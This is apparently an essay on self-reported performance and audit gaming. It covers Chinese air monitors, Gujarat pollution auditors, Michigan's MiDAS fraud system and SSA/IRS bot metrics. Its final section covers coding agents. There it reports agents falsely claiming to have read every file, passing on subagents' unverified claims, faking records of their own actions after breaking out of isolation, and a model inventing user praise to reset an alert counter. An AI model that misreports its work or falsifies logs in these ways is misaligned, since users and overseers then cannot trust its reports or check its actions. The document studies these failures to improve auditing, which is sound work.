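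Lin Yang, an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, finds the rise in contracts convincing but the evidence of manipulation less so. Yang (2026) points out in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* that the satellite data average pollution over a wide area. If a city moved its dirtiest activities from two to eight kilometres away from a station, the station would correctly record cleaner air while the satellite recorded no change. This worry is realistic because other research has found that Chinese cities cleaned up the air close to their monitors. A city might also have innocent reasons to hire a firm it already deals with, and a firm might not want to risk its national contract for a small local one.

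Fisman and colleagues have partial answers. Contracts increased abruptly at the time of the reform, whereas familiarity between a city and a firm would presumably have grown slowly. They also found that rain, which washes particles out of the air, lowered readings by less after a city had signed with its monitor, as one would expect if somebody was already spraying water around the station. This evidence is indirect, but I don't think relocated factories could easily explain it.

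At least one of the six firms took part in fraud. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people in the city of Linfen, including environmental officials and staff of the firm that ran the stations. According to Yang, they lowered readings by 30% to 50% by blocking sampling inlets, spraying the sensors, blowing air at the inlets with electric fans and restarting equipment at night. A former director of the environmental bureau went to prison for two years, and the firm lost its qualification. The case proves that city officials colluded with the monitoring firm, but not that the firm was paid for it through a local contract.

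The reforms probably helped even if Fisman and colleagues are right about everything. A reduction of 3.3% to 5% in reported pollution is far smaller than the third that cities left out before automation, although the two figures come from different periods and methods. Yang adds that a city now loses contracts if it manipulates readings, which it could once do without consequence.

The case also shows that an outside auditor may not be independent. The ministry had ensured that the cities did not pay for the monitoring, but the firms wanted other business that only the cities could give them. An agency that hired a consultancy to audit its housing agent would have the same problem if the consultancy also hoped to work for the agent's vendor. Banning such side contracts could remove the conflict, but Fisman and colleagues note that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring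 work.

### Auditors chosen by the polluters in Gujarat

In Gujarat, auditors openly depend on the factories they audit, which choose and pay them. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

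The rules let the regulator strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and bar a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

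Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They took all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, and randomly selected about half for the new system in 2009 and 2010. The rest went on hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work. They also had a random 20% of the auditors' readings back-checked. A back-check is an unannounced repeat measurement by an independent party. Here, staff from engineering colleges returned to the same chimney or outlet, typically 10 days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants. The colleges were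 licensed for a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. Auditors knew the chance of a back-check but not where one would happen.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers ranked auditors by the average gap between their readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

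To find out how honest the ordinary system was, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of the other factories near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

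The pattern was similar across all pollutants. The table gives approximate shares calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Audit system | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the ordinary system, about 29% of all readings falsely showed compliance. Only about 44% of readings were really above the limit, so auditors had hidden roughly two-thirds of those. The new system cut the share of false readings by 81%.

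Lying may not explain the whole gap, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks came as a surprise. But the low prices suggest that auditors often invented their readings. So does the fact that the back-checks found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. Nobody had a reason to hide those, so the auditors had probably written down a safe number just under the limit without measuring anything.

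The new system doesn't seem to have simply attracted more honest auditors, because some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems, they found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a factory under the new system. Evidently, the same people could be both "honest triers" and "reactive gamers", in Bevan and Hood's terms, during the same season, depending on who had hired them.

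The factories under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average.) The fall was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the result comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping the readings because those factories had a record of violations and their other readings were also high.

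Nearly all the improvement from accurate audits came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to fear punishment. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above 10 times the limit.

More measurement does not necessarily have this effect. The same project also increased government inspections at some factories from about two a year to about four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in a preliminary analysis.

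The experiment tested the new audit system only as a package, so each part's contribution is unknown. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began. This hints that the pay had an effect, but the comparison was not randomised, and something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With back-checks but no random assignment, for example, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

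The researchers estimate that the package cost $1,300 per factory, including what factories spent on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300, but they describe these numbers as far from definitive.

### When a false report pays

A simple condition shows how back-checks and penalties work together. Suppose an auditor gains G from a false report, perhaps in saved laboratory costs or repeat business. With probability p somebody detects it, and the auditor then forfeits the gain and pays a penalty L. An auditor who cares only about money will misreport when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

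(1 − p)G > pL

At p = 0.2 this becomes 0.8G > 0.2L, or L < 4G, so the penalty must be at least four times the gain to make honesty the better choice. If the chance of detection is 10%, it must be nine times the gain, and at 1% it must be 99 times. Each multiple rises by one if the auditor keeps the gain even when caught.

In Gujarat, sampling and laboratory work cost about 20,000 rupees per audit, which an auditor could save by inventing the readings. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least 80,000 rupees to deter this. That is more than the whole fee and far more than the 17,500-rupee gap between the best-paid and worst-paid auditors, so on these numbers we would expect the auditors to have kept cheating.

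The auditors mostly stopped inventing readings, probably because they risked being caught at every factory they audited. An audit team could take on up to 15 factories a year. If it invented the readings at all 15, and each factory had a separate 20% chance of a back-check, the probability of escaping every check would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. A bad result would reduce the team's pay for every audit, and it might also lose its licence and all its future income.

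The new system also reduced the gain from lying (G). Auditors were assigned at random, so a favourable report did not win them repeat business, and they were paid centrally, so a factory could not make the fee depend on the result. Back-checks raised the chance of being caught (p), and pay for accuracy raised the loss from being caught (L). These combined changes may be why the package worked even though none of the penalties was severe.

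Deterrence depends on how likely auditors think they are to be caught. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the beginning, before the researchers had attached any explicit penalty to inaccuracy. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate at ordinary factories after an unexpected back-check at one of them. The condition assumes that the reporter minds losing L, which is much less obvious for an AI system than for an audit firm.

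If a government short of inspectors checked rarely and imposed a ruinous fine for a single mismatch, it could punish honest auditors as well as dishonest ones. Back-checks can be wrong, and pollution can change a great deal in 10 days, so an honest auditor's reading may differ from the back-check. Basing pay on an auditor's average accuracy, as the experiment did, reduces this risk.

The condition also helps answer Yang's question of why a Chinese monitoring firm would risk its national contract for a small local one. If losing the national contract would cost the firm 50 times what the local one is worth, collusion would still pay as long as the chance of detection was below about 2%. The chance may well have been that low, because a change of 3% to 5% in one city's readings is hard to distinguish from the effect of weather, and researchers found it only by comparing many cities over several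 years.

Back-checks raise the chance of detection only while the people doing them stay honest. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over a longer period if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

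## Automated government services that supplied their own success figures

An auditor of an automated service often has only the record that the service created, whereas the back-checkers in Gujarat could return to a chimney and measure it again. In Michigan, software accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and the state took years to find out how many were guilty. Phone and chat bots now handle a large share of enquiries at the Social Security Administration (SSA) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and neither agency has a good measure of how many the bots resolve.

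### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and handled unemployment claims. It decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it to identify fraud and impose penalties from October 2013 to August 2015.

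In about two-thirds of the cases the agency later reviewed, MiDAS flagged a claim, classified it as fraudulent and imposed the penalty without human involvement. In the rest, it flagged the claim and passed it to an investigator.

Some accusations arose because employers report wages by the quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 between January and mid-February, loses the job and claims benefits until the end of March. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. If the software spreads this evenly over 13 weeks, the worker seems to have earned $500 a week while on benefits and concealed it. The agency later admitted that some people had not earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports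 that, as a result, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

The state wanted to stop dishonest people from taking benefits. Counting fraud findings, which are an output, measures that outcome only if the findings are correct. A false accusation raises the count as much as a true one and also brings in a penalty. The agency's penalty fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to legislative analysts cited in the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Those four years apparently began before MiDAS did, so the software cannot explain all of the growth. But anyone judging MiDAS by the number of fraud findings or the money it raised would have thought it a success.

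### What the reviews of MiDAS found

The agency's first review, in 2016, covered 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided automatically. According to Bridge Michigan, reviewers confirmed fraud in only 1,462 of them, which gives an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, so the 93% rate is based on fewer than half of them.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final count. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of these on its own, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. Investigators had been involved in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of them. Altogether, it withdrew about 44,000 accusations (70%) and promised refunds of more than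 $20.8 million.

Investigators probably prevented some mistakes, although the cases they received may have differed from those MiDAS decided alone. The error rate in their cases was still unacceptable for any fraud investigation. An investigator who starts with a case flagged by the software and uses the same faulty wage data can easily repeat the software's mistake.

According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. If so, MiDAS often identified overpayments correctly but wrongly classified honest mistakes as fraud. This explanation deserves some caution because the agency was reviewing its own decisions. The reversals themselves are more credible because they cost the agency money and embarrassed it.

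The appeals system should have revealed the problem earlier. The state's auditor general found fraud in just 8% of appealed cases, Bridge Michigan reports. But people who appeal may be more likely to be innocent than those who don't, and appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about one for every 13 that nobody contested. The auditor general also found that the agency needed to do better at telling people why it was accusing them. That may be why so few appealed, though an official could have concluded that most of the accused were guilty.

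MiDAS matched the data and produced the fraud findings, and officials decided that these could take effect before anyone had looked at them. Officials stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 with an agreement that made the new practices binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The agency's director had lost her post a month before the settlement (Associated Press, 2017).

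### How Social Security measures a wait

The SSA pays pensions and disability benefits, and its national phone line received about 94 million calls in the fiscal year ending September 2025. A bot that can answer 74 common questions handles some of these calls. Callers can also ask for an employee, and the system offers to call them back if they would have to wait more than five minutes.

The agency's main measure is the "average speed of answer". Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that it was 15.9 minutes in fiscal 2025, down from 27.9 the year before. Callers who stayed on the line until an employee answered waited an average of 59 minutes.

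The difference comes from how the agency counts callbacks. In *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the SSA Office of the Inspector General explains that the agency records a wait of zero for anyone who accepts a callback when the system first offers it, however long the callback takes to arrive.

Suppose ten people call and ask to speak to an employee. Five hold for 60 minutes each, and five accept a callback that comes after 110 minutes. The agency divides the 300 minutes of holding by all ten callers and reports an average of 30 minutes. The next month the waits are the same, but eight people accept a callback and only two hold. The reported average falls to 12 minutes, even though the average time until a caller speaks to someone has risen from 85 minutes to 100.

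If a bot also handled ten other calls that month and the agency counted each as a wait of zero, the average would halve again, to six minutes, without anyone reaching an employee sooner. Government Executive's *In partisan letter, Bisignano shifts blame on 1-800 call times* (2025) reports that some officials feared the SSA had begun to do something similar by counting the time it takes to reach the bot. The inspector general's description of the formula doesn't support this, since the average covers only callers who asked for an employee.

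The real figures show the same pattern as the invented ones. In fiscal 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had waited on hold. They also made 23.8 million callbacks, after an average wait of 108.6 minutes. The table shows the results that different ways of counting would give.

| What the average counts | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| Only callers who held | 59 minutes |
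| Callbacks too, as zero (the SSA's method) | 17 minutes |
| Callbacks too, at their actual length | 95 minutes |
| Callbacks and the 34.7 million bot-handled calls, all as zero | 8 minutes |

The second result is slightly above the published 15.9 minutes because the inputs are rounded annual figures. The third counts an hour waiting for a callback the same as an hour on hold, which overstates the burden of callbacks, since people can do other things while they wait. None of the four includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service because callers gave up, missed their callback or got a busy message, or because the agency cancelled the callback at the end of the day.

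### Accurate figures and the agency's defence

The inspector general concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. Both findings are fair to the agency, which emphasised them in its response (Social Security Administration, 2025). The average speed of answer fell from about 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. Over the same months, the average wait for callers who stayed on hold fell from 100 minutes to 19, so callbacks don't explain the improvement.

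But "accurate" here means only that the auditors recalculated the figures from the agency's phone system data and got the same results. This shows that the agency applied its formula correctly, but not whether the formula measures what callers care about.

The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, wrote that career staff prepare the figures using a long-standing method that several administrations have reported to Congress. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he invented the measure to flatter himself, but it doesn't explain why he and the agency used "average speed of answer" and "wait time" interchangeably, as Nextgov reports.

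Bisignano also changed which figures the public could see. In spring 2025 the agency's website showed current hold and callback times. In July the agency removed them and kept the average speed of answer, the number of callers served, the calls handled by automation, and the share of calls answered within certain times. Bisignano told lawmakers he didn't want to discourage people from calling. KVIA reported that, before a later update, the site gave an average of 18.5 minutes just above a chart showing that fewer than half of calls were answered within two hours.

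Staff of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic critic of the administration, tried to check the figures by calling the line in June 2025. They waited an hour and 45 minutes on average, although many of their calls dropped. The agency's data for that month show a wait of 64.5 minutes for people who held and an average speed of answer of 13.3 minutes. The staff survey was partisan and probably unrepresentative, but it led to the inspector general's audit.

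The causes of the improvement are also disputed. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. The inspector general credited both these employees and the new phone system, but did not examine whether service in the field offices suffered. English hospitals had also moved staff to the departments the government was measuring.

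The Social Security Administration reports an average of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026 and credits its "digital-first strategy", according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). It also reports that call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls. The inspector general's audit covers only fiscal 2025, not these figures.

### Callers the bot "served"

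The Social Security Administration leaves calls that end with the bot out of its average wait time but counts them towards the number of people it has served. It reported serving 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than in the previous year.

Automation accounts for all of this growth. It handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, an increase of roughly 31 million over the year. The total rose by about 27 million, so employees must have served around four million fewer callers. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figures come from an older phone system and the auditors did not check them.

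The agency chose to describe everyone the bot handled as "served", but it also made a counting error by recording the bot's responses instead of calls. A caller who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office could count as two calls. The agency corrected this in April 2025, and the inspector general considers the figures accurate from May onwards.

Since the correction, the agency has counted a call as abandoned within the automated system if the caller hangs up before responding or completing a task. There were 3.8 million such calls between May and September. A caller who got an answer to the wrong question and then hung up would seem to count as served. Senators had received reports of such answers and of the bot disconnecting callers too early (Government Executive, 2025), but these reports don't show how often either problem occurs.

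After calls, the agency asks people whether it solved their problem, but only if they spoke to an employee. In fiscal 2025, 87% of those who answered said it had done so on the first contact. The agency collects opinions on automation through a website form that covers all its services, and it reviews transcripts of the bot's conversations itself. So it has no resolution rate for the 34.7 million callers the bot handled, and it counts them as people served even if the bot closed the call without solving the problem.

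In a July 2025 letter, Warren asked for the missing figures, including the share of the bot's calls that were dropped, transferred or ended without a solution (The Hill, *Warren wants answers from Social Security chief on phone wait times*, 2025). The inspector general found that the agency did not measure dropped calls, only calls that the caller disconnected.

### Chatbots and phone lines at the IRS

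The IRS uses a chatbot that gives prepared answers, without generative AI, to people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Users who need more help can move to a live chat with an employee. The agency's outside auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined both services in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025, although it had no performance measures for live chat or its chatbots. An internal document had linked a fall in phone calls to the chatbots. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration concluded that the IRS could not support this claim because it had never analysed how the chat services performed. Calls could have fallen because the chatbots answered people's questions or because people gave up.

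When a chatbot session ended without a transfer to an employee, the bot asked whether the information had been helpful. It then thanked users and told them, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." Officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

The IRS gave a different account to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that had asked for a measure of whether bots resolve people's problems. *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* includes the IRS's reply that it already collects survey data on its chatbots and voicebots, including whether the bot helped. The two accounts may refer to different bots or dates, since TIGTA looked only at the debt collection service. The Taxpayer Advocate Service responded that satisfaction surveys don't show why a conversation failed, and it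 still wants a measure of quality.

TIGTA tested the chatbot directly. It followed 206 paths through the bot's menus and found inadequate responses, such as broken links, in 29 of them. It also typed in 53 search terms. For 44 of these, the bot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient answer, and in some cases the bot returned computer code. The IRS says it has since corrected the links and the answers.

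The live chat records were not much better. They showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three. Employees were probably leaving finished chats open, which distorted the calculated length of each chat.

The IRS made a more deliberate choice in how it classified live chats. Employees used the same closing code for chats they had "resolved" and chats they had "deflected" by sending the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. Even with deflected chats included, only 46% of about 636,000 chats in 2023 and 2024 counted as resolved. The IRS also leaves out people who gave up before reaching an employee, which raises the share to 58%. The underlying records are too unreliable for either percentage to be exact. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, including one to check that its chat data are accurate and complete.

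The IRS was less receptive to criticism of its phone figures. For the 2024 tax filing season, it reported that 88% of callers who wanted an employee reached one, after an average wait of three minutes. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect* (2025) showed that these figures covered only 33 phone lines. Across all 60 staffed lines, the level of service was 63% and the average wait was eight minutes. Each transfer also counts as a new wait, so a caller who waits ten minutes in each of three queues is counted as three ten-minute waits instead of one thirty-minute wait.

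The IRS's level of service measure excludes calls on the automated lines, so it doesn't show how well or badly the bots perform. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has recommended in *Improving IRS Telephone Service* that the measure include calls answered by automation. That would give a fuller picture of demand, but if every automated answer counted as a success, a bad bot could raise the score.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS publicise the broader figures for the whole year. The IRS refused, arguing that the level of service doesn't measure taxpayers' experience and that wait times for more than a hundred lines would confuse the public. TIGTA pointed out that the IRS already monitors the average across its staffed lines, so publishing it would take little work. The auditors had no access to the source data and relied on reports from the IRS, so, as with England's "audit hole", only the agency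 could check the raw numbers.

The IRS replaced its level of service measure in January 2026 and planned to add a "Customer Response Rate" by October. The new rate would combine answered calls, answered live chats and closed paper cases, and report the total as the percentage of taxpayer inquiries resolved. Answering a call doesn't necessarily resolve the inquiry, and about a third of calls in fiscal 2024 went from one employee to another without a solution. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has told the IRS that the new rate must also measure whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

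An auditor can find this out for a sample of calls without a new survey. TIGTA listened to 200 recorded calls that employees had answered on two IRS phone lines and found that about a quarter of the callers had received poor service (*About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*, Journal of Accountancy). The SSA already keeps transcripts of its bot's conversations, so an outside auditor could read a random sample of those.

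## Coding agents that report work they did not do

A coding agent opens files, edits them and runs commands in a software project, then tells its user what it has done. Like the phone bots, it leaves a record, but part of this record needs no interpretation. The software around the agent logs the contents of every file it opens, so anyone can check whether it read the files it claims to have read.

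The hypothetical housing agent reread its 10,000 files before it reported 98.5% accuracy, but coding agents often report a full review after skipping part of the reading.

### How OverclaimBench works

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that measures overclaiming. The paper defines overclaiming as an agent reporting work that its own activity log shows it did not do.

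The researchers first assembled five sets of files. Three contain code: a billing service (100 files), the configuration of a cloud system (100) and a payments service awaiting release (221). The other two are a set of 240 mathematical proofs and a set of 519 documents from a software team's backlog. In each set they planted one to four serious defects, such as code that stores full payment card numbers, and recorded which lines a reviewer would have to read to find them.

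They then asked twelve models to review each set 20 times, write a one-page brief and explain how they had scoped the review. Eight were proprietary models running in their developers' own coding software. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each set was short enough for any of the eight proprietary models to take in all at once. Nobody broke a tool, hid a file or pressed the agents to claim success. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs.

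Finally, the researchers compared each report with the log. If the agent had left any file unopened, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) was given the report and a list of the opened and unopened files. It classified the agent as having admitted the gap, not mentioned it or falsely claimed a full review.

### Unopened files and missed defects

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). They falsely claimed a full review in 409 of these, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, which together account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs. A user who assumed a full review whenever the agent did not admit a gap would have been right only 37% of the time.

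In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. In one review of the proofs, Claude Opus 5 did disclose to the user that it had left 113 unread, calling them "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The table shows how much the models differed. The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs, and the final column is the sum of false claims and silence, apart from rounding differences.

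| Model | Opened every file | False claim | Silence | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
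| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 96% |

Grok-4.6 did not disclose the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews. Counting only false claims would miss these omissions and make it look like the most honest model by far.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most (76.8%), although their users at least knew to look again. The mix of tasks explains part of these differences, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to spot. But reading clearly matters, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had entered their context and 1.8% when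 they had not.

### Delegating the reading

Some agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which work on them and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 to 195, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But 93.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 80.7% without subagents.

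Across complete and incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports fell from about 46% without delegation to 30% with it. Delegation therefore makes a report less likely to mislead the user, but it also makes the agent less likely to mention a gap when there is one. One possible reason is that the main agent repeats its subagents' claims. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such claims "without verifying them".

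Within each family, the more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews than the less capable ones.

### Why the test is lenient, and where it is weak

In OverclaimBench, a file counts as opened if at least one line that appears in no other file reaches the agent's context, even through a search or a subagent. Skipping the rest of the file never counts as an overclaim. The results would be worse under a stricter standard, since agents read all of these unique lines in only 19.3% of runs.

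The test also does not require any assumption about intent. An agent that lost track of what it had read would get the same verdict as one that set out to deceive, because both reported work to the user that they had not done. The regulator in Gujarat could have treated an invented pollution reading the same way, whether the auditor was lazy or corrupt, because nobody had measured the chimney. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for reports that look complete, but their measurements do not depend on this explanation.

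The 67.9% comes directly from the logs, but the 80.4% depends on the judge model. The researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. Most of its inconsistencies were about whether a report made a false claim or merely didn't mention that the work was incomplete, which would not change the 80.4%. This is good evidence that the judge is consistent, but it could still misread a report the same way all eight times.

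A critic could fairly defend some of the silent runs on the grounds that a good reviewer searches for likely problems instead of opening every file and needn't apologise for it, although the agents had been asked how they scoped the review. That doesn't excuse the 52.8% of incomplete runs in which the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything.

The rates are probably not typical of all agent work. The researchers used only five tasks and developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also chose large, nested sets of files partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. An end-of-month review of 10,000 benefit claims would be closer to the large sets than to the simpler ones.

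The method also relies on an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents meant to run in isolation hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence that agents had faked records of their own actions. An auditor therefore needs a log that the agent cannot write to.

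### Reports from real coding sessions

Two studies suggest that the problem also occurs outside tests, in ordinary software work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

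That figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport. It also leaves out every false report that the developer believed, or noticed and fixed without complaining. Among the few episodes of any kind with a visible resolution, agents corrected themselves unprompted in about 3%.

Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often per message over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of their objections. This growth appeared in the combined data but was not statistically significant for command-line agents or code-editor agents separately, so it may partly reflect the increasing use of command-line agents, where misreporting is a more common complaint.

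In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of sessions instead of relying on complaints. They drew 500 sessions from one of the two collections that Tang's team had used, took at most one work report from each, and compared 435 reports with the records of what the agent had done beforehand. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradict or do not support. They found three or more in 57 reports.

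This definition is broader than overclaiming in OverclaimBench because it includes true claims that the agent made without good evidence. The figure could also be too low, since the researchers could not settle some claims and did not count those as unfaithful. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so they may not represent work inside companies or governments.

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. A claim can belong to more than one type.

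| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Announcing that a task is done when a required part is missing |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | Naming one component as the cause of a fault without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Calling a new version healthy after a check of the old one |

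In many cases, the agent did real work but overstated what it had achieved. One user could see only part of a list of findings, so the agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page and search again to see all the serious ones. But the page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had changed the limit would have missed the problem, which only trying the search would have revealed. A benefits agent could similarly record a correct payment instruction without checking that the money arrived.

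Fixing such problems took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was under six minutes, so a few difficult cases account for much of the average.

The researchers also built an automatic checker using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It compares each claim in a report with the earlier records, guided by the types of error they had identified. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims in the report. Some of the gain may not carry over to other definitions of an unfaithful claim, because the researchers' definitions shaped both the checker and the labels they scored it against.

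### What developers measure themselves

AI companies now test for false reports before they release a model and publish some of the results in "system cards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, describes an automatic check that flags training episodes in which the model's final account contradicts what it did. On tasks shared with older models, the check flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison.

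These rates are far lower than those in OverclaimBench, where Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of all its runs, nearly 200 times the 0.20% that Anthropic reports across its training. Both figures can be correct, because Anthropic's check deliberately flags only clear-cut cases and covers a wide mix of tasks, while OverclaimBench consists of long reviews where agents are prone to stop early. An agency planning to use a model for tedious file reviews would learn more from a test like OverclaimBench.

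Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, and reports that Mythos 5.1 makes fewer of them than earlier models. Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, conducted many of these sessions and judged them, so the company is using one of its products to grade another, although it also publishes unfavourable findings about the model. In one case from its internal monitoring, Fable 5.1 was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter. Anthropic found such erratic behaviour in fewer than 0.001% of the outputs it monitored.

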